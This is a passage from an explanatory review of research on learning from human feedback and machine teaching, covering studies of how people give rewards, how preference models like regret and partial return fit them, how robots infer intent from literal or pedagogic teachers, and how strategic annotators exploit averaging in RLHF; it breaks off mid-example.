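Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. People might instead think a dog cares only about its next treat. A dog like that doesn't plan ahead, so it never discovers the loop, and praising every correct step teaches it well. The questions about what dogs like didn't rule this out, since a dog can enjoy a series of treats without being able to plan for it. Either way, a learner that plans ahead shouldn't simply add up people's praise. Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man program avoided this by treating feedback as judgments of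 single actions.

### Rewards for the next step

A learner that treats rewards as judgments of the last action can still misread them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, and people could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also click on an object to attach the reward to it, but the algorithm did not use this information and counted every reward as feedback on Sophie's last action.

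Many people used these rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. In the clearest cases, they rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf. Sophie had no reason to leave either there, so a positive reward could only mean that she should pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 people gave such rewards. If someone rewards the empty bowl just after Sophie has put down the spoon, she learns that putting down the spoon was a good idea.

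People also gave far more positive than negative rewards (69.8% were positive on average). Most people favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Some participants said they expected her to learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped giving negative rewards because she didn't visibly react to them.

The participants also changed their teaching as they learned how Sophie worked. Many stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference. They gave more rewards per action as training went on, apparently because they could see the rewards were helping. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards, so this adjustment came at the wrong time. Even so, 17 of the 18 managed to teach her the task. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that a learner could get better teaching by showing people more of its internal state.

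### Ratings that depend on the learner's past

People also take into account what a learner seemed to know earlier. Sarin and Cushman showed 243 people 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. Participants knew which object was worth 100 points (the others were worth 1 point each) and had to guide a learner towards it using only ratings from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2).

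The researchers scripted the learner's choices. Its second choice had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. Its fourth always had two correct features, but which two depended on the participant's group.

| Correct features in the fourth choice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Shape, which it had right twice before, and pattern | −0.27 |
| Colour, which it had right once before, and pattern | −0.93 |
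| Tone and pattern, both new | −1.32 |

All three objects were worth 1 point and were equally similar to the target, so a teacher reporting their value accurately would have rated them the same. A teacher trying to convey the most new information would have rated the last one highest, because the learner had found two new correct features, but people rated it lowest. Sarin and Cushman think people wanted to establish common ground with the learner before adding to it. People may instead have marked the learner down for forgetting the shape and colour, which it had previously got right. Either way, a learner that treated the ratings as a record of value would wrongly conclude that the three objects differed in value.

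Different people also rate the same mistake differently, and this can have a large effect on what a machine learns. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to pick the one valid combination of three cards out of 12. A wrong answer could be partly right in two ways, by including some of the correct cards or by meeting some of the game's four requirements. Nine people's scores depended only on the correct cards, seven people's only on the requirements, and 20 people's on both.

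Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's 34 scores and used it to score millions of new examples. They trained a separate neural network on each person's formula. On average, the networks found the right cards on 62.9% of new boards, but individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. People who knew machine learning, AI or the game well weren't significantly better teachers than those who didn't.

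The gap between the networks may be larger than the gap between the people. Each formula added a fixed number of points for every correct card and every requirement met. Real participants gave a correct answer 9.87 on average and a wrong one 4.20, and the formulas shrink the difference between a near miss and a correct answer. Networks trained on people's actual scores might therefore have done better. But the study shows that a consistent, reasonable teacher can still suit a particular learner badly.

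### False beliefs and visible errors

Feedback also depends on what people believe about the world. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route to a cookie past holes in the ground. They told some people that the ground was firm and others that it was slippery. Everybody had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether what they had been told was true. Participants then chose between routes, corrected a route by dragging it, or stopped the elf by placing obstacles in its way.

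People who believed the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. The instructions shifted feedback by roughly one standard deviation, whether the pictures showed grass or ice. Between a third and a little over half of the shift was linked to how likely people thought the elf was to slip. The rest may have come from beliefs that the question about slipping didn't measure, or from people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. The researchers found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't solve the problem.

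A learner that assumes people know the ground is firm will infer from this feedback that they dislike walking near holes, when they just want the cookie and are wrong about the ice. The learner may then keep taking long detours in places where everybody knows the ground is safe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* made a similar point about people's beliefs about the agent's abilities.

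People also give different kinds of feedback when they see a robot fail. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six short videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm succeeded in two videos, and in the other four it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. One group could rate part of a video as good or bad, or say how the arm should move, while the other group could type whatever feedback they liked.

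People spent longer on the videos with errors and gave more detailed feedback about shorter parts of them. People who could choose between ratings and instructions mostly rated the successes and gave instructions after the errors. An interface that accepts only ratings therefore loses information after errors, when it would help the robot most. A person who starts giving instructions has probably seen something go wrong, so the choice of feedback is also informative.

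### Training people to fit the algorithm

Designers usually respond to findings like these by changing the learner's model of people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to change people's answers to match the model. Their participants compared short pieces of a van's route across a grid. The van lost 1 point for each move, and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

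There are two common models of how people make such comparisons. In the *partial return* model, they prefer the piece with the higher score so far. In the *regret* model, they prefer the piece that gives up less of the best score the van could have achieved. Suppose the van starts five moves from its destination, and two possible routes each cover three moves:

| Route | Score so far | Moves still needed | Best possible final score | Regret |
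|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for two coins | −1 | 6 | 43 | 2 |
| Straight towards the destination | −3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |

The partial return model scores the detour 2 points higher than the alternative, and the regret model scores it 2 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the detour therefore has an 88% chance of being chosen in the first model and a 12% chance in the second. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will overestimate how much they like coins. The two models hardly differ for most language model training, where people judge one complete answer. They differ more for robots and for AI agents that work through many steps.

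Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions:

1. They displayed each route's score so far, or its regret, next to the route. This isn't practical in real use, because it requires knowing the reward function already, but it shows how far people can be influenced.
2. They taught people to work out one of the two numbers and to choose by it. Participants practised on other maps and found out after each choice whether they had followed the rule.
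3. They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making".

The first intervention had about 40 people per group, the second had 10 and the third had 9. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's choices, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
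|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number and training on the same task had significant effects for both models, while the other two interventions had significant effects only for partial return. The evidence from training and from changing the question is weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treated several hundred choices as independent even though about ten people per group made them.

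Regret training may have failed to carry over to the new spaceship task because regret is harder to calculate than partial return. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 among people trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already leaned towards regret.

The wording of a question can have unexpected effects. In a follow-up, the van could enter tunnels that led to random places. One question was meant to make people consider where the van ended up as well as what it earned on the way. It had no significant effect on that, but it moved people significantly towards the regret model.

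Closer agreement with the model usually led to a better reward function. The researchers trained agents on the reward functions learned from people's choices and counted how often the agents came close to the best possible score. Results mostly improved with all three interventions. The clearest exception was training people on partial return for the same task, which produced worse reward functions than no training. The researchers still write in their conclusion that all of the training helped.

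They blame a weakness of the partial return model itself, which often can't determine the reward function even from perfectly consistent answers. One reason is that the compared routes always have the same number of moves. Suppose the learner adds 2 points to the reward for every move. As long as neither route reaches the destination, this doesn't change which one scores higher. But each move now earns a point instead of losing one, so the agent may do best by driving around forever.

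### Whether training distorts the report

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions don't change what people value, only how they express it in their answers. That seems right for regret. "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to consider what could happen next, so asking about decision-making makes the question clearer. People trained on regret also rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7.

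For partial return, the average agreement was only 4.2. The researchers had told these participants to ignore how much the van was likely to score later, even though that is a sensible reason to prefer a path. Someone who follows this rule gives a true answer to "Which path has the highest score so far?" but may give a false one to "Which path do you prefer?", so whether the feedback is literal or altered depends on the question stored with it. If the file contains only the choices, a later user may conclude that people care more about coins than about arriving. The report of 20 for B caused the same problem for anyone who didn't know about the halving.

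The experiments can't show whether training distorts people's own values, because the researchers assigned the values. Everybody learned that a coin was worth 1 point, and the researchers could check the result against that number. An annotator who compares two excerpts from a chatbot's conversation may care about something the scoring rule omits, such as whether the user felt rushed. Marking her answers wrong until they fit a formula could train her to ignore that concern.

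Changing the algorithm would often be safer than training people. The regret model fitted untrained people better than the partial return model did in every comparison above, so a designer could use it without training anyone. But it takes more computation, because the learner has to estimate the best possible final score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that no model will fit everybody exactly, so there will always be some gap that training could reduce.

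The regret model also relies more on people's beliefs than the score so far does, since that score depends only on what has already happened. To judge whether a decision was good, a person has to know what it could lead to, and someone who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery will misjudge it. One option is to ask both questions and label the answers, because a learner given only one answer would miss something. In the researchers' example, people would say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

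Training that corrects people's beliefs is the easiest kind to defend. If an annotator knows that the ground is firm, her feedback reflects her values more accurately, whichever AI learns from it, and nobody has to tell her which answer to give.

### Telling the teacher what the learner knows

Teachers can also have false beliefs about the learner. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) gives the example of a household robot that several people teach to set the table. On Monday, one person shows it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday, another teaches it about mugs. The first person then teaches it about mugs too, because she doesn't know that it has already learned this.

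They measure how far the teacher's picture is out of date as

$$D = \log_2 \frac{\text{possibilities the teacher thinks remain}}{\text{possibilities that really remain}}.$$

Suppose she thinks the robot has eight candidate rules left, but someone else has already ruled out six of them. Then *D* = log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. She may choose an example that would rule out four of the eight. If all four are among the six already ruled out, the robot learns nothing from it.

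The robot can correct her with an *understanding statement*, a true statement about what it has learned. Mirenzi and Admoni express these statements in the same form as the lessons: each shows two table settings and marks the one the robot has learned is better. A simple robot gives the statement that best sums up its current belief. Their proposed method uses second-order theory of mind (ToM-2), so the robot also models what the teacher thinks it knows and picks the true statement that would correct her most. In the example, that statement would rule out all six old possibilities in her picture of the robot's knowledge and bring *D* to zero.

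They first tested this in simulations with four teachers who took turns. The table shows how many rounds the robot needed to learn the reward function fairly well, for each feature in the reward function.

| Who chooses the examples | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The robot, by asking questions | 1.6 |
| Teachers who don't know what the others taught | 1.1 |
| The same teachers, with ToM-2 statements | 0.95 |
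| Teachers who always know what the robot knows | 0.8 |

With 20 features, that comes to 32, 22, 19 and 16 rounds. Even teachers whose picture of the robot was outdated did better than a robot that asked its own questions, and with the ToM-2 statements they recovered about half of what they had lost. Simple summaries of the robot's belief helped with 10 features, but not with 20 or more.

Next, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Every participant went through three conditions. Before each of the participant's lessons, the robot gave a ToM-2 statement in one condition, a simple summary in another and nothing in the third.

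The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward function with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or with simple summaries. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person difference. If those differences follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.30 means about 62% of people did better with the statements than without them. The final belief also reflects the co-teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much regret people's own lessons removed. ToM-2 statements again did better than no statements, by 0.24, but their advantage over simple summaries was only 0.07, which could easily be chance.

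Unlike training people to follow a preference model, this remedy doesn't require anyone to change an answer. The teacher still gives true examples and only chooses them better, so the result is selected feedback. The remedy does require a learner that can accurately report what it has learned. The robot in the study could check each statement against a list of the reward functions it had not ruled out, but a neural reward model has no such list. The robot's design also assumed that people would take in every statement completely and remember it. Simulated teachers were built to do so, which may be one reason the statements helped them more than they helped people.

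## When the teacher or the learner misjudges the other

In Malik and colleagues' game, the robot takes a cook's pause as a request for a sandwich, and it is mistaken if she has only stopped to think. A robot that takes people literally makes the opposite mistake and misses the hints of a cook who is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asked which mistake does more harm.

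### Grass and pavement

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. At first it considers both answers equally likely. If the grass is forbidden, everybody keeps to the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who only wants to reach her goal, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

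Suppose the robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal human, now gives "the grass is fine" a probability of 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, gives it zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were fine. If she was in fact teaching, the literal robot is less sure than it could be that the grass is not fine. The pedagogic robot can make a different mistake: when she wasn't teaching, the grass may be fine even though the robot is certain it isn't.

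To measure how much these mistakes matter, suppose that crossing the grass saves 10 minutes and asking the human whether it is allowed takes 2. The robot crosses only if it is sure that it may. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot asks, because a one-in-three chance of saving 10 minutes is worth more than the 2 minutes spent. The pedagogic robot sees no reason to ask.

| Human | Robot | Minutes saved if the grass is fine | If it is off limits | Average |
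|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 10 | −2 | 4.0 |
| Literal | Literal | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs never come out in the reverse order in any game where human and robot share one payoff, *U*. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the robot that does best with her. Let $H_1$ be a human who adjusts to $R_0$ and does at least as well with it as $H_0$ did, and let $R_1$ be the robot that does best with $H_1$. Then:

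1. $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because no robot does better with $H_1$ than $R_1$.
2. $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.
3. $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because no robot does better with $H_0$ than $R_0$.

Together, the three lines rank the pairs in the same order as the table, with two pedagogic partners first and a literal human with a pedagogic robot last.

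A literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human, even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as her adjustment doesn't make things worse.

Despite this ranking, which robot to build depends on how many people teach. In the example, the pedagogic robot gains a minute over the literal one if the human is teaching and loses a minute if she isn't, so it is the better choice whenever more than half of people teach.

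### Sixty demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes of 60 people from *Showing versus doing*. One group had just played the game, while the other knew they would also earn the points scored by a learner who studied their route. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so the robot had to pick the correct reward function out of eight.

In simulations where people followed the models exactly, the pedagogic robot did best with pedagogic humans, as the theory predicts. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports the same for simulated teachers and learners in tasks with several goals. With the real demonstrations, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching, which also fits the theory. But it did slightly worse than the literal robot even with people trying to teach.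 That difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the literal robot is better with such people, but the test showed no benefit from the pedagogic assumption in the one case where it was supposed to help.

Part of the reason may be that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of that group, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's. So real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. Nobody has identified these differences, but the literal robot was more robust to them.

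### Better predictions, worse inferences

As a remedy, Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of people, in which a person chooses each step either literally or pedagogically, with some probability of each. An even mixture predicted the teaching group's behaviour far better than either pure model, but a robot that used the mixture was no better at inferring the reward.

They show how this can happen with a small example. People want either P or Q and can take a left, middle or right route. The robot has nine records. Of the three people who wanted P, two went left and one took the middle. Of the six who wanted Q, two took the middle and four went right. Two models of people agree about those who want P but not about those who want Q:

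| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants P (both models) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wants Q, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Wants Q, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly and makes them four times as probable as model 2 does. To infer what someone wants, however, the robot needs a model only for the middle route, because the left and right routes give the goal away under both. If the robot starts by considering P and Q equally likely, model 1 leaves them at 1/2 each after a middle route. The probability it gives to the three true goals is then (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives P a probability of 1/3 and Q 2/3, which makes (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 2.)

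Model 2 does better here because its error cancels out the robot's mistaken assumption that half of the people in the records wanted Q, when two thirds did. If the robot had started with the right proportion, model 1 would also have scored 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. The example is still relevant because a robot seldom knows how common each goal is, and a designer who corrects only one of two cancelling errors can make the robot worse. Even with the right proportions, if two models are both imperfect, the one that predicts people's routes better can be worse at inferring their goals, if its advantage comes from routes that make the goal obvious.

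### How wrong a model of people can be

A learner can also be wrong about things other than how people teach. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that a wrong assumption about the behaviour harmed reward inference much more than the behaviour itself. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. A robot that assumes she can see both concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one.

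Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how fast the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model of human behavior. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence, which is large when people often do things to which the model assigns a low probability, and infinite if they do something to which it assigns zero probability.

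Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs from the model by as little as one likes, and whose demonstrations still lead to a squared error in the reward's parameters of more than half the largest possible. But this human has to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to do that.

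The second theorem sets a limit on the error for better-behaved humans:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\times\,\text{average KL divergence}.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ are the parameters the robot infers, $\theta^*$ are the true parameters, and *c* is a constant that describes how people's choices respond to the reward. The theorem requires, roughly, that once a growing reward has made an action less attractive, the action never becomes attractive again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. In their tests on grid worlds and a lunar landing game, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

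A better model of people lowers only the limit on the error in the inferred reward. The error can still rise beneath that limit, as it did in the example with three routes, so the limit doesn't guarantee the steady improvement that Hong and colleagues take it to imply.

The same measure helps explain the asymmetry between the two robots. Suppose the grass is fine to cross. A pedagogic human always crosses it, and the literal robot gives this a probability of 1/2, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. A literal human takes the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot gives this a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. A robot that allowed for both kinds of human would avoid the infinite error, though the mixed model in Milli and Dragan's test did not improve accuracy.

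### When people can see what the robot inferred

Other experiments found clear benefits when the learner considered why the teacher had chosen particular examples. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020), 48 people got two robots to reproduce patterns on a seven-by-seven grid by placing a few of the symbols. The white robot treated all patterns that fitted the symbols as equally likely. The blue robot favoured the patterns that a helpful person would have used those particular symbols to show. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the blue robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Some noticed that it could work out a pattern's size from opposite corners.

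These people saw the robot's new guess after every symbol, so they could correct a bad inference immediately, and they became more efficient with practice. The people in Milli and Dragan's data never saw what the robot had concluded. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

The benefit can also depend on the kind of message. Using the mushroom guides' messages, Sumers and colleagues found that reasoning about the guide's intentions raised the tourist's expected reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The tourist assumed the descriptions might be exaggerated, but the real guides had mostly told the truth.

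A literal learner isn't always the safe choice either. In the simulations of *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), learners that took everything literally struggled to learn a language from a speaker who relied on hints. Explicit speech helped even sophisticated listeners when their vocabulary differed slightly from the speaker's. So the teacher is partly responsible for being explicit when she doubts that the learner shares her assumptions.

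### Adjusting to the wrong learner

The second line of the proof behind Milli and Dragan's ranking holds because it defines $H_1$ as someone whose adjustment works with $R_0$, the learner she actually has. The ranking therefore doesn't show that adjusting is safe for a teacher who misjudges her learner. If she reports 20 for B to a learner that turns out to be unbiased, she loses 5, whereas she would have lost nothing by reporting the truth.

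Whether a teacher should fit her demonstration to a constraint she suspects depends on how likely the learner is to have it. Suppose her best goal is worth 1.0 and her second-best goal is worth 0.9, like the stars and pluses in the earlier grid world, and the constraint would keep the learner from the best goal. If she demonstrates the second-best goal, she gets 0.9 whether or not the learner has the constraint. If she demonstrates the best goal, she gets 1.0 from a learner without the constraint and about 0 from a learner with it. With a probability *p* of a constraint, that averages 1 − *p*, so she does better on average by demonstrating the second-best goal when *p* is above 0.1.

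For other payoffs, let *a* be what she loses by fitting her feedback to a constraint that the learner doesn't have, and *b* what she loses by ignoring one that it does have. Fitting pays when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

| Case | *a* | *b* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best goal worth 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Second-best goal worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Second-best goal worth 0.9, and a constrained learner still gets 0.6 from the best demonstration | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
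| Reporting 20 for a B worth 10 | 5 | 4 | 56% |

In the first case, a mild suspicion is enough to justify the second-best demonstration, because it does little harm if she is wrong. She needs much better evidence to justify the false report about B, because it harms an unbiased learner more than the truth harms a biased one.

### Wrong about what the learner believes, or how fast it learns

A teacher can also misjudge the learner to varying degrees. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied a learner that gives every possible rule a score. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's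 expected error below a target ε.

Errors about the starting scores do limited harm. If the teacher's estimates are at most a fraction δ too high or too low, the learner's error stays below

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

With a target of 0.1% and estimates that are up to 80% off, the learner's error is still at most 0.9%.

Devidze and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for the learning rate. However small the teacher's error about the rate, the learner ends up wrong at least half the time on some tasks, and teaching takes far more examples than necessary on others. To see why, suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the teacher wants to cut a single wrong rule's score to a thousandth, using only examples that contradict it.

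| Rate the teacher assumes | Examples she gives | Score that really remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1/1,024 |
| 0.1 | 66 | almost nothing |

A teacher who thinks the learner is quick stops far too early, and one who thinks it is slow gives 56 examples too many.

They tested this with a simulated learner that had to tell moths from butterflies, using 160 images and 67 possible rules. Teaching still worked well when the teacher was wrong about the starting scores, had labels for only half the images, or saw their features slightly differently from the learner. The last two results depend on the data having no crucial outliers. In one of their diagrams, two extreme examples are enough to teach the rule, and a teacher who lacks them needs six. Errors about the learning rate harmed teaching as the theory predicts.

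Devidze and colleagues traced most of this damage to stopping at the wrong time, and much less to choosing poor examples. A teacher could therefore avoid most of it by checking the learner's progress and stopping when it has learned.

A learner can also make reasoning errors that even a well-informed teacher can't plan for exactly. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) point out in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* that most models of teaching assume the learner reasons from examples without error. In their model, the teacher instead looks for examples that will probably lead the learner to an approximately correct rule. They included a small study of language models as learners, where such errors are a realistic concern.

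### Asking, compromising and checking

A teacher who is unsure about the learner can quiz it before teaching, choose feedback that suits every learner she might have, or teach first and check the result. We can compare these options in the case with two goals. Suppose there are ten lessons, the learner acts after each one, and the quiz is free and always right. The table shows the average value per lesson.

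| Teacher's plan | 10% chance of a constraint | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always demonstrate the best goal | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Always demonstrate the second-best goal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Demonstrate the best goal, check, and switch if it fails | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Quiz the learner first | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Checking wastes one lesson if the learner has a constraint, and it beats the compromise as long as the chance of a constraint is below about 53%. With only two lessons, that threshold drops to 18%. The quiz always does best in this comparison, but only slightly better than checking, so it may not be worth even a modest amount of extra effort. The comparison assumes that a failed lesson does no harm beyond the lost lesson. If a constrained learner could do serious damage while trying to copy the best demonstration, the teacher would have to quiz it or compromise.

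A teacher who knows less about the learner may have to give it many more examples. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) considers a teacher who doesn't know which rules the learner can form. In one example, the learner looks at just one of *k* features. The teacher could teach it with two examples if she knew which feature, but if she doesn't know and can't interact with the learner, she has to label all 2*k* items.

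The teacher can do much better if she can interact with the learner. In each round, she tests the learner's current rule on every item. She gives more weight to the items it gets wrong and adds some of them to the lesson, favouring those it has got wrong repeatedly. She stops when it makes no mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 items and 1,000 possible rules, and a fully informed teacher would need two examples. For a 99% chance of success, she is then guaranteed to need at most about 264 examples on average, instead of 1,000. But testing may take 22 rounds, or 22,000 answers from the learner. That is easy for a program but too much for a person, and Dasgupta and colleagues say that their method suits machines better.

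A teacher that knows more about the learner has less work to do. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), the teacher and learner represent the data differently, so the teacher sets "exams" to estimate the learner's current state. The learner provably learns faster this way than it would without a teacher. But when the learner gives few answers, the estimates become unreliable and the demonstrations less useful, according to *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*. Dasgupta and colleagues also assume that the learner can form the correct rule. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner’s Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to learners that can't, with the teacher aiming for the best available approximation.

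**Feedback that suits many learners** doesn't require the teacher to question each one, but it usually takes more examples. *No Learner Left Behind* (2017) looks for the smallest lesson that keeps even the worst-taught learner's error below a set level. One of its cases uses ridge regression, which applies a penalty that pulls an estimated slope towards zero. If two learners have different penalties, no finite lesson can teach both the exact slope.

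An approximate lesson can work for both learners. Suppose the true slope is 1, the penalties are 1 and 2, and the teacher can't use points beyond *x* = 1. To bring both learners within 0.01 of the true slope, she needs 198 copies of the true point (1, 1), but only 50 copies of the slightly false point (1, 1.03). That is about three quarters fewer copies. But the false point would leave a learner with no penalty 0.03 off, while the true point would teach it the exact slope.

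The effort such a lesson takes depends on how far apart the most extreme learners are, not on how many there are. Teachers can therefore save effort by grouping similar learners, and *No Learner Left Behind* shows that teaching each learner separately doesn't always take the least effort. Teachers also need to know something about the learners to group them. In the simulations in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), the more errors a teacher made about her students, the fewer she could teach together before their results dropped.

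Constrained and unconstrained learners copy the second-best demonstration equally well, so a teacher who settles on that compromise can use it for years without discovering that her learner was unconstrained. She could find out by occasionally demonstrating the best goal, though the lesson would be wasted if the learner couldn't follow it.

**Checking afterwards** needs the weakest assumptions about the learner, because the teacher only has to recognise good behaviour. It covers errors in the learner's reasoning and the teacher's mistakes about its learning rate. The adaptive teachers in *Learner-aware Teaching* relied on it to find a learner's limits. But a pass applies only to the learner tested. If the teacher keeps adjusting her feedback until one learner passes, that feedback may fail with the next, as happened with the rewards that people had tuned to a single algorithm.

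The teacher also has to check the learner's choices against her true values, not the feedback she gave. If she checks against the feedback values of 6, 20 and 15, an unbiased learner that picks B over C appears to have chosen correctly. She will notice that B is worth 5 less to her than C only if she has kept a record of B's true value, 10.

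## Teachers who steer the learner to their own ends

A teacher who checks the learner against her true values finds out whether the lesson worked for her, but not whether it was good for anyone else. The search for a teaching set works the same way whoever chose the target. Suppose a shop uses the learner that halves B to advise a customer, for whom A, B and C are worth 6, 10 and 15. Someone who knows about the halving and wants the customer to choose well reports 20 for B. If the shop earns more on B, it can use the same knowledge to report 40. The learner then acts on values of 6, 20 and 15 and recommends B, so the customer gets an option worth 10 instead of 15.

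Someone who teaches her own assistant can pursue her own goals without harming anyone. Conflicts begin when several people teach the same model and want different things from it.

### Why averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three colleagues share a writing assistant. Each rates how formal it should be, from 0 to 100, and the developer sets its formality to the average rating. Ruth wants 20, Tom wants 30 and Nadia wants 70, so if all three rate honestly, the setting is 40.

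Nadia can raise the average to 50 by reporting 100. If the other two find out, each does best to report 0, and the average falls to 33. That is further from Nadia's 70 than the average would have been if everyone had been honest. None of the ratings in the file (0, 0 and 100) is anyone's actual opinion.

If the developer uses the median, honest ratings give 30. Nadia can't raise that, because Tom's rating stays in the middle whenever hers is 30 or more, and a lower rating could only pull the result down. Ruth can't lower it for the same reason, and Tom already has the result he wants. So as long as each person prefers results closer to her own ideal, the median is *strategyproof* here, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting.

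However, the median doesn't reflect how much people care. Suppose the assistant could end every summary with a joke. Two colleagues would like this a little (+1 each) and the third would hate it (−10). The median is +1, so the assistant adds the jokes, even though the average is about −2.7.

### One strategic annotator

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in RLHF. Each of *k* annotators has a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across annotators. A strategic annotator answers every comparison as if she had different weights. She can also exaggerate the strength of her preferences by choosing more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency.

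They first show that two recent methods for learning from people who disagree, one of which maximizes total reward, are not strategyproof. In a concrete version of their example, one annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about examples. The first answer scores 0.5 on both features. The second scores 0.75 on brevity and has no examples.

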